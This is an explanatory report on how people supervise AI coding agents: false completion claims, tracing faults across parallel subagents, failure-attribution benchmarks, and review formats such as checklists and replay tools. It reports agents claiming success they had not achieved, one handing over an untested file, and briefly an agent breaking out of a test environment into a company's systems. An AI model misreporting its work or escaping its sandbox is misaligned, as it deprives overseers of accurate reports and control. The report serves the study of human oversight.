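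The agent often had evidence that it had failed. In the robot tests, a fresh model given only the last images the agent had received identified about 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Clear error messages may not help much. When the researchers had the robot system report each failed movement, the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. An agent can get confirmation that each movement worked and still be wrong about the whole task, much as the web-shop agents were after every test had passed.

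Agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, and compared their final reports with the development records. The records didn't support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both trial cases, but the file it handed over differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or unfinished work contradicted the records.

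That is a small sample from one kind of task, but it suggests that supervisors should spend their limited checking time on claims that work is finished, such as "All three jobs are done," rather than on admissions that something wasn't tested. If the export subagent had written that it never tried the download with more than fifty orders, the developer could have believed it immediately and run that test.

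## How can a supervisor tell which of several parallel agents did what?

When the support desk can't find its account, or the accountant finds orders missing, the web-shop developer will want to know which subagent was responsible. The lead agent's summary is a poor place to look, because summaries leave out most actions even when one agent did all the work. The developer might be asking which agent took an action, who told it to, or which earlier choice caused a fault that appeared later, and the answers can involve different agents.

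*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organizations, separates causal attribution (which agent caused an outcome) from principal attribution (who authorized the action).

### Who acted, who gave the order and what caused the fault

The developer may not be able to find a record of which agent took an action. The subagents report to the lead agent, which combines their reports into its own, so the developer gets one account of all the agents' work. Research data has similar gaps. About 44% of the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues analyzed don't identify the coding tool that produced them. The researchers also merged subagents' output into the turns of the agents that had started them.

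A shared file makes this worse, because one agent can erase another's work without either detecting it. Suppose the pagination and export subagents both read the file at 2:10. The pagination subagent adds its limit of fifty and saves the file at 2:20. The export subagent adds its download to the copy it read at 2:10 and saves that at 2:30. Unless the software checks whether the file has changed since 2:10, the second save erases the limit. The diff then shows only the download, and the developer would probably conclude that the pagination subagent had falsely reported finishing its job, although the report was true when the subagent wrote it.

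To find out whose instruction an agent acted on, a supervisor has to check what the agent that started it asked for. Suppose a developer asks for old test data to be cleared out, and a clean-up subagent deletes every customer with "test" in the name. The lead agent may have passed on the request word for word, and the subagent may have decided to search customers' names for "test" itself. Or the lead agent may have told it to delete those customers. The delete command is identical in both cases, so the developer needs the message that the lead agent sent when it started the subagent.

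The export fault is even harder to attribute to one agent, because several contributed to it and each acted reasonably. The pagination subagent did what the developer wanted. The export subagent reused an existing function, which is usually good practice. The lead agent gave them jobs that depended on the same function, apparently without telling either about the other, and later reported that everything was done. A different choice at any of these points would have prevented the fault.

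*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three reasons why the search for a cause can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but the decisive step hard to identify. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In that case, only the participating agents as a group can be held accountable. The framework treats incomplete records and hard-to-identify steps as problems that better record-keeping can solve. That seems too optimistic about identifying the decisive step, since software that reads complete records still picks the wrong one most of the time.

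### Supervising three agents at once

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. The developers started each session themselves and gave every instruction directly, with no lead agent in between, but people still forgot what they had asked for. One "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot" across the sessions, and couldn't find the instructions for the first window on returning to it.

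Eleven of the 14 tried to avoid the problem by splitting their code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch one another's output. One who let agents overlap in the same project spent more time reconciling the differences than it would have taken to do the jobs one after another. Seven kept text files of each task's decisions and outcomes, partly for themselves and partly to feed into the agent's next session.

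In a survey of 16 other developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, 15 had difficulty reconstructing the decisions their agents had made, 14 had run into overlapping or conflicting edits, and 11 struggled to recall what the agents had already accomplished.

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which runs alongside the developer's usual coding tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another and which will change the same file. A logger ties each session to its task and keeps the full record and shorter summaries. A dashboard shows which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer.

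In the paper's example, which resembles the web shop, the planner finds that a pagination fix and a data export will both change one file, and recommends doing them one after the other. Working in that order would have kept the web shop's subagents from overwriting each other. It might not have prevented the export fault, since a subagent that starts after the limit is in place can still call the function without noticing the limit.

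The 16 survey participants each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without, using GitHub Copilot both times. They had 20 minutes per app to finish six tickets (written requests for a change). Ratings ran from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
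| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly missed |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions succeeded in redirecting the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large and may understate the benefit. With ParallelPilot, 14 of the 16 participants finished all six tickets and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used it first also said they applied what they learned when they later worked without it.

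The measure most relevant to attribution is people's own rating of whether they knew what each agent was working on. It improved less than the other awareness ratings, and the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Self-ratings of awareness also tend to reflect confidence more than knowledge.

More importantly, participants didn't have to review code, handle pull requests or merge the agents' work. The researchers compared the recordings with the code to confirm that each finished ticket corresponded to a real change, but this doesn't establish that the change was right. Participants were also at the screen throughout each 20-minute session. The experiment therefore shows that a good overview helps people keep up with agents while they run, but not that they could judge the finished work or trace a fault to the agent that introduced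 it. Asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

Some participants thought the overview had a drawback. Two said that they normally checked each session in turn, which refreshed their memory of what it was doing. Another described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation." This is a mild version of the out-of-the-loop problem, and it would matter most to someone trying to work out afterward which agent had done what.

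### What the records can prove

An agent's activity can leave several kinds of record, and each supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate branch or working copy for each agent | Whose workspace an edit came from | Faults that appear only when the work is combined |
| Label on a commit | Which account or tool saved the change | Which subagent made it, if they share a label |
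| Session identifier on each log entry | Which session issued a command | Who started that session, and why |
| Parent-child record | Which agent started which | Effects between agents that didn't start each other |
| Stored inputs | What an agent had been told when it acted | Whether it made use of what it was told |

Git, which most software projects use to store versions of their code, lets each agent work on its own branch. A worktree is a separate folder holding one branch, so several agents can edit the same project at the same time without touching one another's files. One of the interviewed developers used branches and worktrees so that sessions wouldn't interfere. Another kept to one branch at a time because several became confusing. If each web-shop subagent had its own branch and nothing else wrote to it, the developer could immediately tell which subagent had added the limit and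 which had written the download.

Separate branches can make a fault harder to attribute, however. The export subagent's branch would produce a complete download, because the order function there would still return every order, and the order list would work as intended on the pagination subagent's branch. Git reports a conflict when two branches change the same lines, but these changes are in different parts of the file, so Git would merge them without a warning. The accountant's download would stop at fifty orders only in the merged version. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) has a category for this kind of fault, in which software combines the results of parallel work incorrectly, and warns that blaming an agent is sometimes a mistake.

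The developer can use the branches to find where a fault came from. If a download of more than fifty orders works on the export branch and fails after the merge, the fault came from combining the two pieces of work. This check works only if the subagents committed to separate branches that still exist. Many teams squash a pull request when they merge it, which turns its commits into one and removes the separate steps from the main history.

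Git branches can't show which agent deleted the customer records, because all three subagents could reach the same database and Git doesn't track its contents. Giving each agent its own virtual machine, as Cursor does, doesn't solve this if the machines all connect to one live database.

The author name on a commit is weak evidence of which agent did the work, because Git stores whatever name the software making the commit supplies and doesn't check it. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence, since it shows that the holder of a particular key signed the commit. But if three subagents use the same key, or the lead agent makes all the commits, the signatures don't show which subagent did what. Copilot's commits link to the log, where a supervisor has to look for more detail.

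A session identifier on each log entry would show that the delete command came from the clean-up subagent's session, and a parent-child record would show which agent started that session. Software monitoring tools have long kept such records. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) describes tools built on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. These tools show a run as a tree of spans. Each span is one operation, such as a command, nested under the operation that called it. The developer could start from the deletion, open the clean-up subagent's span, then the lead agent's, and reach the original request.

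The tree shows which agent directed which, but the developer also needs the messages passed between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of failed runs with full records for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Each step has a number, the agent's name, its full input, its output and, where it used a tool, the arguments, result and status. In an older collection that kept only the agents' outputs, they judged that developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of 184 cases. If the web shop's log lacks the lead agent's message to the clean-up subagent, the developer can't tell from it who chose the word "test".

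A parent-child record can't explain the export fault, because neither the pagination subagent nor the export subagent started the other. They are connected because one used a function the other had changed. Provenance is a record of where something came from and how it reached its present state. The World Wide Web Consortium published a general standard for it, PROV, in 2013. PROV has separate relations for attribution, for acting on another's behalf and for deriving one thing from another. These correspond closely to the developer's three questions, but PROV only provides a format for recording the answers. Software can easily record that one agent started another, and it can find that the download calls the order function. Recording that an agent relied on something it read an hour earlier is harder, because the dependence may exist only in the agent's reasoning.

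### Can software find the responsible agent?

Researchers have tried giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it which agent and which step caused the failure, a method called automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

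In the dataset, a mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing that action with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. If there are several such mistakes, the earliest is the decisive error.

In 2025 the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Showing the model the whole log at once was the best method for naming the agent, but on average it did worse than random guessing at naming the step. Going through the log one step at a time was best for naming the step.

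Results have improved a great deal since then. The table compares tests in which the model wasn't given the right answer to the original task. The short logs, of ten steps at most, come from teams of agents that software assembled. The long logs have between 5 and 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by people.

| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
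|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025, best figure in each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2026 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE* | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

There are only 58 long logs, so the difference between 29.3% and 31.0% is a single log. These logs are the most like a real background run, and the best software finds the step in less than a third of them. The highest score for naming the agent on these logs is 72.4%, from CHIEF, a rival method that Bakish and colleagues compared with their own.

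Better models explain part of the progress, but the arrangement of the log also matters. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent into one block without changing the text. In short logs, this raised the older Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in identifying the step from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, and its accuracy in identifying the agent fell by four points. The same grouping may well help people read mixed logs, but the experiments did not test that.

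The full method maps what each agent passed on to others and starts from the step where the error is visible. It works backward, moving the blame to an earlier step that the later one drew on only if the log confirms that the later step shows the error it inherited according to the map. A supervisor can do this by hand. The download is short because it calls the order function, which returns fifty because the pagination subagent changed it, as the developer had asked. The tracing stops there because the change was correct for the order list. The error entered when the export subagent used the function for a job it no longer suited.

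*BLADE* focuses on these handovers between agents. In one of its examples, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Checking only the program or the last agent would not reveal where the error arose, because the program was correct and the last agent repeated what it received. BLADE therefore checks whether the receiving agent at each important handover introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Adding these checks raised accuracy on the step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over a version that recorded only which steps depended on which.

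### Why some of the scores are too flattering

Guo and colleagues also report 80.9% accuracy in identifying the faulty step in another set of Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% on the long logs in the table. Researchers created the easier set by taking working runs and deliberately making one step go wrong. These runs are also shorter, which probably explains some of the gap.

Planted errors can leave marks that reveal the faulty step without any diagnosis. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two other agent systems from the same collection of planted errors. A simple word-counting program that read each step in isolation, without the task or the rest of the log, identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with any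 reasoning was almost always right. GPT-4.1, which had to infer the faulty step from the log, was right in 58.8% of runs.

Models trained on these examples learned the shortcut. They scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. High scores from trained models therefore need checking. One such model, *ASCon* (2026), scored 81.6% at identifying the agent and 63.9% at identifying the step on its main test, but we can't tell from these scores alone whether it has real skill or learned a shortcut.

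The length of the records is another problem. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, which would take a person about 15 hours to read. Models had to classify the first error that mattered and identify the part of the system at fault. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to settle early on a plausible explanation and leave much of the record unread. When the researchers repeatedly told it to challenge its answer and look at evidence it hadn't yet examined, its F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608. Asking it only to reconsider raised the score to 0.479, though for GPT-5.5 the two prompts worked equally well. On short logs, extra rounds often led a model to abandon a correct answer.

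Human investigators face the same difficulty. Raj and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators recovered more than 70,000 messages and files and had to review them repeatedly because each pass turned up evidence that earlier ones had missed.

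These tests are easier than the web-shop developer's situation in two ways. First, the software analyzed only runs already known to have failed, whereas the developer has a summary that lists all three jobs as done and no reason to investigate until somebody complains. Second, exactly one agent acts at each step in Who&When, so an earlier step can affect a later one but two agents never edit the same file at the same moment. The accuracy of these methods could be quite different, and is probably lower, when agents work simultaneously.

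### When there is no single culprit

People who study these logs often disagree about which steps led to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another thinks that starting with code was fine and blames a later step. Both views are reasonable, because the analysts have different ideas of how the task should have gone.

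The definitions used for scoring also differ. Who&When blames the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, if another agent had the job of catching a mistake and failed to, the blame goes to the step where that agent failed. In the web shop, the Who&When definition might pick the moment when the lead agent split the work, if that counts as a mistake. Chen and colleagues' definition would pick the lead agent's failure to check the combined result before reporting success, if checking was its job. Both definitions blame the same agent, but for decisions at opposite ends of the run. This may be one reason why software and experts agree more often about the agent than about the step.

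In and colleagues conclude that models have seemed worse at attribution than they are, because tests with one official answer mark other sensible answers as wrong. When they sampled a model several times, its answers matched the views of different experts quite well. Their criticism of the tests is fair, and accepting more than one answer should raise scores somewhat. But some questions have only one right answer, such as which agent issued the command that deleted the customers, and a model that names another agent is wrong.

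When a question has no single answer, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them and suggest fixing those with the most support first. This approach suits the export fault better than naming a single cause. The list might include the lead agent's division of the work, the limit in a shared function, and the export subagent's reuse of that function. Each suggests a different repair: having one subagent do both jobs, putting the limit in the order page instead of the function, or giving the download its own query.

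## Which review formats help people judge finished work correctly?

After the web-shop developer learns which subagent wrote the download, they still have to decide whether it is right. A good review format would lead them to reject this pull request and accept a sound one, and make them more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Researchers have only recently begun to compare formats on agents' finished work. So far, the new formats have mostly saved people time, and have raised confidence more clearly than accuracy.

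### A flowchart, a cited summary and a checklist

After watching people struggle with Magentic-UI's wordy log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present a finished run. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order. The cited summary briefly explained the answer, and clicking an underlined phrase opened the supporting screenshot. The checklist, which wasn't chronological, listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, and then the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

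Twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of them from the first study, imagined that they had assigned the tasks and come back to the results. Each format came with three answers to check, two of them wrong. Participants could also reply that they had too little information to decide, and the researchers accepted this as correct for some tasks. The full log stayed open beside every format.

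| Format | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist looks by far the best, but each format had its own tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to spot. The extra two minutes are also hard to interpret, because people may have been checking more carefully or struggling to follow the format. The recorded times include thinking aloud and typing reasons.

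Participants also ranked the three formats and the original log, and on average they liked the log least. But those who ranked them by how well each would support checking put the log first because of its detail.

### Why a sensible process misleads people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." This reasoning would often be sound with a colleague, since someone who plans a job well will usually notice when a step goes wrong. But an agent can follow a good plan and still read the wrong figure off a page without noticing.

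A flowchart of the plan for the web shop's export would hide the misreading, because it would show the subagent reading the order code, writing the download and running the tests, as a good programmer would. One participant thought a flowchart could expose an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. But it can also expose a missing step. Another participant correctly rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required.

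Visible evidence had a similar effect. One person accepted a wrong answer because the display offered evidence for every criterion they could think of. When there were several screenshots for one point, five people didn't open them all.

But people felt lost when a format left out the process. One said the context in the checklist was "very torn apart". Another found errors hard to judge in the cited summary because it could reverse the order of the steps. When steps are in order, a reader who finds an early mistake knows to distrust everything after it. People consulted the original log eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the summary.

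These two findings are compatible. To check one claim, such as the price of a child's ticket, a reader needs to know where the agent got it. The agent's process is good evidence of that, but people also used it to judge whether every other step went well, though it is poor evidence of that.

### Assumptions and things the agent didn't find

Half of the participants praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. A log or a set of citations shows how the agent reached its result, and one participant complained that this leads the reader down the same path when other sources might give a different answer. A stated assumption shows where the agent could have chosen differently. If the agent reports "Assumed that every customer with 'test' in the name is test data" instead of "Cleaned up old test data", the web-shop developer has a specific claim to question and might remember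 the support desk's account.

People also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One person preferred the checklist because it showed this, while the other two formats conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any." In an extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, an agent asked to name the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia answered from what its model already knew, without relying on any web page. A blank display of source pages would make this much easier to notice than a log, where the reader would have to spot that a search was missing.

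*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested the idea on runs that people had left alone. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions, and an agent worked on them. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each left about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Each participant then reviewed one run in an ordinary workspace, with a chat panel and a file viewer, and the other in Atlas, a tool that draws the run as a tree whose branches show what the agent pursued, postponed and ruled out. The reader can go through the tree step by step, ask questions about the current step, and open a card explaining why the agent took it.

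All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Their median workload rating fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. The chat panel also contained the postponed and rejected options, about 28 per run, but participants rarely found them in the running text. Eight participants treated the abandoned branches as a list of things to try next.

Suh and colleagues measured how well people thought they understood the run, and such self-ratings tend to follow confidence. Some participants found Atlas and the ordinary workspace about equally useful for judging whether the findings answered the research question or contradicted one another. Three felt better oriented in the ordinary workspace. Atlas seems to make decisions easier to find, but it is still unclear whether people then judge them better.

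An agent's stated assumption helps a reviewer most when the reviewer tests it. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another. Developers can register their own conversion rules, and a coding agent that was adding a feature wrote that its new code would still use them. The reviewer checked by registering a rule and running the new code, which ignored the rule. The diff alone would not have suggested that test so directly.

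In one study, AI reviewers checked 339 pieces of agent-written code. They found 23.0% of the known problems with the diff and the project's files, 25.9% when they also had the full log, and 30.4% with a map that linked points in the log to evidence. Giving them only the agent's messages worked almost as well as the map, at 29.0%. People may not benefit in the same way, though they have even more reason than a model to want the log condensed.

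### Ticks beside the log

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist next to the full log. Clicking a requirement scrolled the log to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a red cross meant something contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant the answer was unknown.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the linked checklist for four and the plain log for the other four, with about five minutes per answer and free use of the web. The agent ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the second study used. The counts below are calculated from the reported averages.

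| Measure | Plain log | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The difference between 73% and 77% is two judgments out of 48, both about right answers that people had rejected when they had only the log. The checklist didn't help people catch any more errors. They caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with it, but with so few cases that could be chance.

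The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the plain log, people who accepted a wrong answer were usually less sure than people who accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful warning sign. With the checklist, the two groups were about equally sure. The checklist therefore appears to have made confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right, when a review format should make it a better one. This comparison is based on only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, and the reported margin of error runs from almost no effect to a very large one.

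The researchers suspect that the ticks misled participants. They had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so any requirement that the log wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. One participant remarked that a check mark makes the system seem "100% confident". A checklist for the web shop would probably have a tick beside "The download contains all orders", because the export subagent had concluded that it did.

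People also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed the error elsewhere. After several of these checks, they may feel that they have finished the review. One participant recognized this limit, saying they had to trust that the agent's search was complete because they could only check "certain facts".

The experiment may understate the checklist's effect. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which would have narrowed the gap between the displays, and several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. A checklist would matter more there, and it could help by directing a short review to the right place or do harm because nobody would check the ticked items.

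### Reopening the agent's search

Zhang and colleagues' tool, HANSEL, lets people repeat part of the agent's work. It opens working versions of the web pages behind an answer, restores the agent's search terms, filters and sorting, and highlights the relevant parts. In one run, an agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. Someone using HANSEL can see the wrong location on the page, change it to Detroit and get the correct result, with the student filter and price sorting still in place.

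Fourteen people from a large university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. They had to submit the correct answer even when the agent's was wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and a standard chat display with the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included a step-by-step log. Eight of the fourteen had never used an AI tool's agent mode.

When people got the answer right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the standard display, and they rated the work as less effort with HANSEL. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL (82%) and 42 of 56 with the standard display (75%), a difference that could well be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the standard display.

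Screen recordings help explain why HANSEL saved time. With the standard display, people kept switching between the agent's answer and their own browser, where they reapplied its search filters one at a time, and some ignored the answer and did the task from scratch. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 with the standard display.

This fits an older finding. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A page with the agent's filters still in place makes a real check easy, whereas most explanations only add more to read. Of the formats tested on agents' work, such a page seems to me the most promising, though the accuracy gain is unproven.

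Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, but that average includes both right and wrong submissions, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was justified. Some participants used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly checked whether the agent had taken the steps they expected and then accepted the answer, the same mistake the flowchart encouraged. All of them probably checked more than they would at home, because a researcher was watching and had asked for correct answers.

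HANSEL suits searches because they are harmless to repeat. A tool that repeated the clean-up subagent's work to show the developer what had happened would delete more customer records. For the export, the nearest equivalent would be a button that runs the download on a copy of the shop's real data.

### Rearranging a diff

Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and programmers are unhappy with this. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) surveyed 1,355 professional developers. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best, and 63.9% feared that it might make them miss bugs. About two thirds wanted better tools, such as ones that group files that depend on one another or let reviewers choose the order. These are opinions, and the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues showed that people judge such effects badly.

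Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova (2026) built *CG-Diff*, a tool that groups changed functions into chains of calls and shows each calling function above the functions it relies on. In 15 pull requests they examined closely, 58 of the 110 functions a reader needed to understand a caller were in a different file from the caller.

In the web shop, this arrangement would place the order function, with its new limit of fifty, directly under the download that calls it, so the developer would not have to connect two distant parts of the file from memory. Like an ordinary diff, it would still leave out the monthly sales total.

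Seven developers with review experience each read one pull request in this form and one in GitHub's. With this form, they oriented themselves faster and scrolled and searched less. But they found it disorienting when the same function appeared in several chains, and changes outside any function were easier to overlook. The study was about navigation and didn't test whether people found more faults.

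Such a test can detect only a small gain if its questions are easy. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten developers judged whether agents' work was fit to approve. They were right in 18 of 20 cases with fragments of source material, and in all 20 with the same material arranged in a cross-linked ledger. The test could not have shown a larger gain, because the developers made only two wrong judgments without the ledger.

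### Finding facts about a run

Some formats help people look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared a display that separates an agent's reasoning, commands and files with the standard dashboard of Hermes, an open-source agent. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced. With the new display they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right. With the dashboard they took 145 seconds and got 80% right, though one very low score accounts for part of the gap in accuracy.

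Every answer was somewhere in the record. As in the air-defense experiments, the participants also knew what to look for, but a returning supervisor often doesn't.

Chatting with an agent about its run has the same limitation. One participant in the Atlas study said that with the ordinary workspace they had to be "precise in my prompting" to get information they could see in the tree. Three of the 12 people who tested the linked checklist also wanted a chat, so that they could ask the agent to justify particular points. Combining the two seems sensible, since people could use the chat to ask about what they notice in the display, but neither study measured whether asking questions made people more accurate.

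Recordings have had even less testing. Two participants in the flowchart study suggested an animation of the agent's browser as a natural way to show its process, but instant replay failed in the aircraft experiments, which is a reason for caution. Cursor's videos of the finished program might do better, but they would still show only the cases the agent chose to try.

### Feeling sure and being right

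Review formats don't fully explain misplaced confidence, since people are often too sure of code that merely looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automated checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained an error that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic behavior.

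People found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether they had fixed the error (4.30 in the first round of three tasks) or missed it (4.12). People evidently relied on a passing check even though they knew it proved little. The web-shop developer, who has no such warning, is in a worse position.

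Time spent on a task was a much better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked also helped somewhat. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden error and missed another, thoroughness ratings were almost a point higher for the one they fixed. Supervisors may therefore find it more useful to ask themselves whether they checked as carefully as usual than whether they feel confident. Experience with agents made no difference, although skill in Python did.

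An obvious failure made people more alert, but only briefly. They caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the task just before it had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are small numbers from a few participants, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference held up when the researchers allowed for that. If the effect is real, a supervisor who has just rejected a bad pull request will probably review the next one well and the one after that less well.

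### Making people judge first

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest cognitive forcing functions as a remedy, meaning steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's output. A common version has people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this has reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have, mainly in experiments with single decisions. But in one study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three different forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

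An experiment on video advertisements made with AI shows why it might matter whether reviewers see an AI judge's findings before forming their own view. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers looked for scenes in which the advertised product looked wrong. They marked 58% of scenes when the judge's findings were on screen, while reviewers of the same advertisements marked 26% when the findings were hidden. One person who reviewed them both ways, two weeks apart, marked 57% with the findings and 19% without. Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products, although fewer than half of its findings matched labels from people who hadn't seen the findings.

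This shows that people who see a machine's verdict first tend to end up near it. The unaided reviewers weren't necessarily right, since they may have missed real faults that the judge pointed out. The verdict in that case was that something was wrong. In a completion summary, the verdict is usually that nothing is wrong, and it may sway a developer just as easily.

The closest test to agent work is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). An AI wrote a plan and a draft for each of five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. The study had 214 participants in four groups. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no questions.

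The people who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and the researchers recommend that approach. But its advantage was statistically reliable only against the "what if" questions, not against asking nothing. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the result reversed, with the assumptions group less likely than the group without questions to judge the drafts accurately. I wouldn't build a review process on those numbers. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another case where preference did not match performance.

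None of these experiments tried a forcing step on a finished agent run. The usual forcing step, in which people form their own view before seeing the AI's, is possible for a decision like whether a patient is dangerous but doesn't transfer easily to finished work. The web-shop developer can't redo two hours of work before opening the pull request, but they could write down what total the download should match before reading the summary. That would give them a standard that didn't come from the agent.

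Supervisors could also take a short quiz before approving work. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, used a model to write 27 questions about sites that participants had just made. All the questions were factually accurate. Participants answered 76% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 87.5% on questions about what the website offered, but 62.5% on questions about which functions its code contained.

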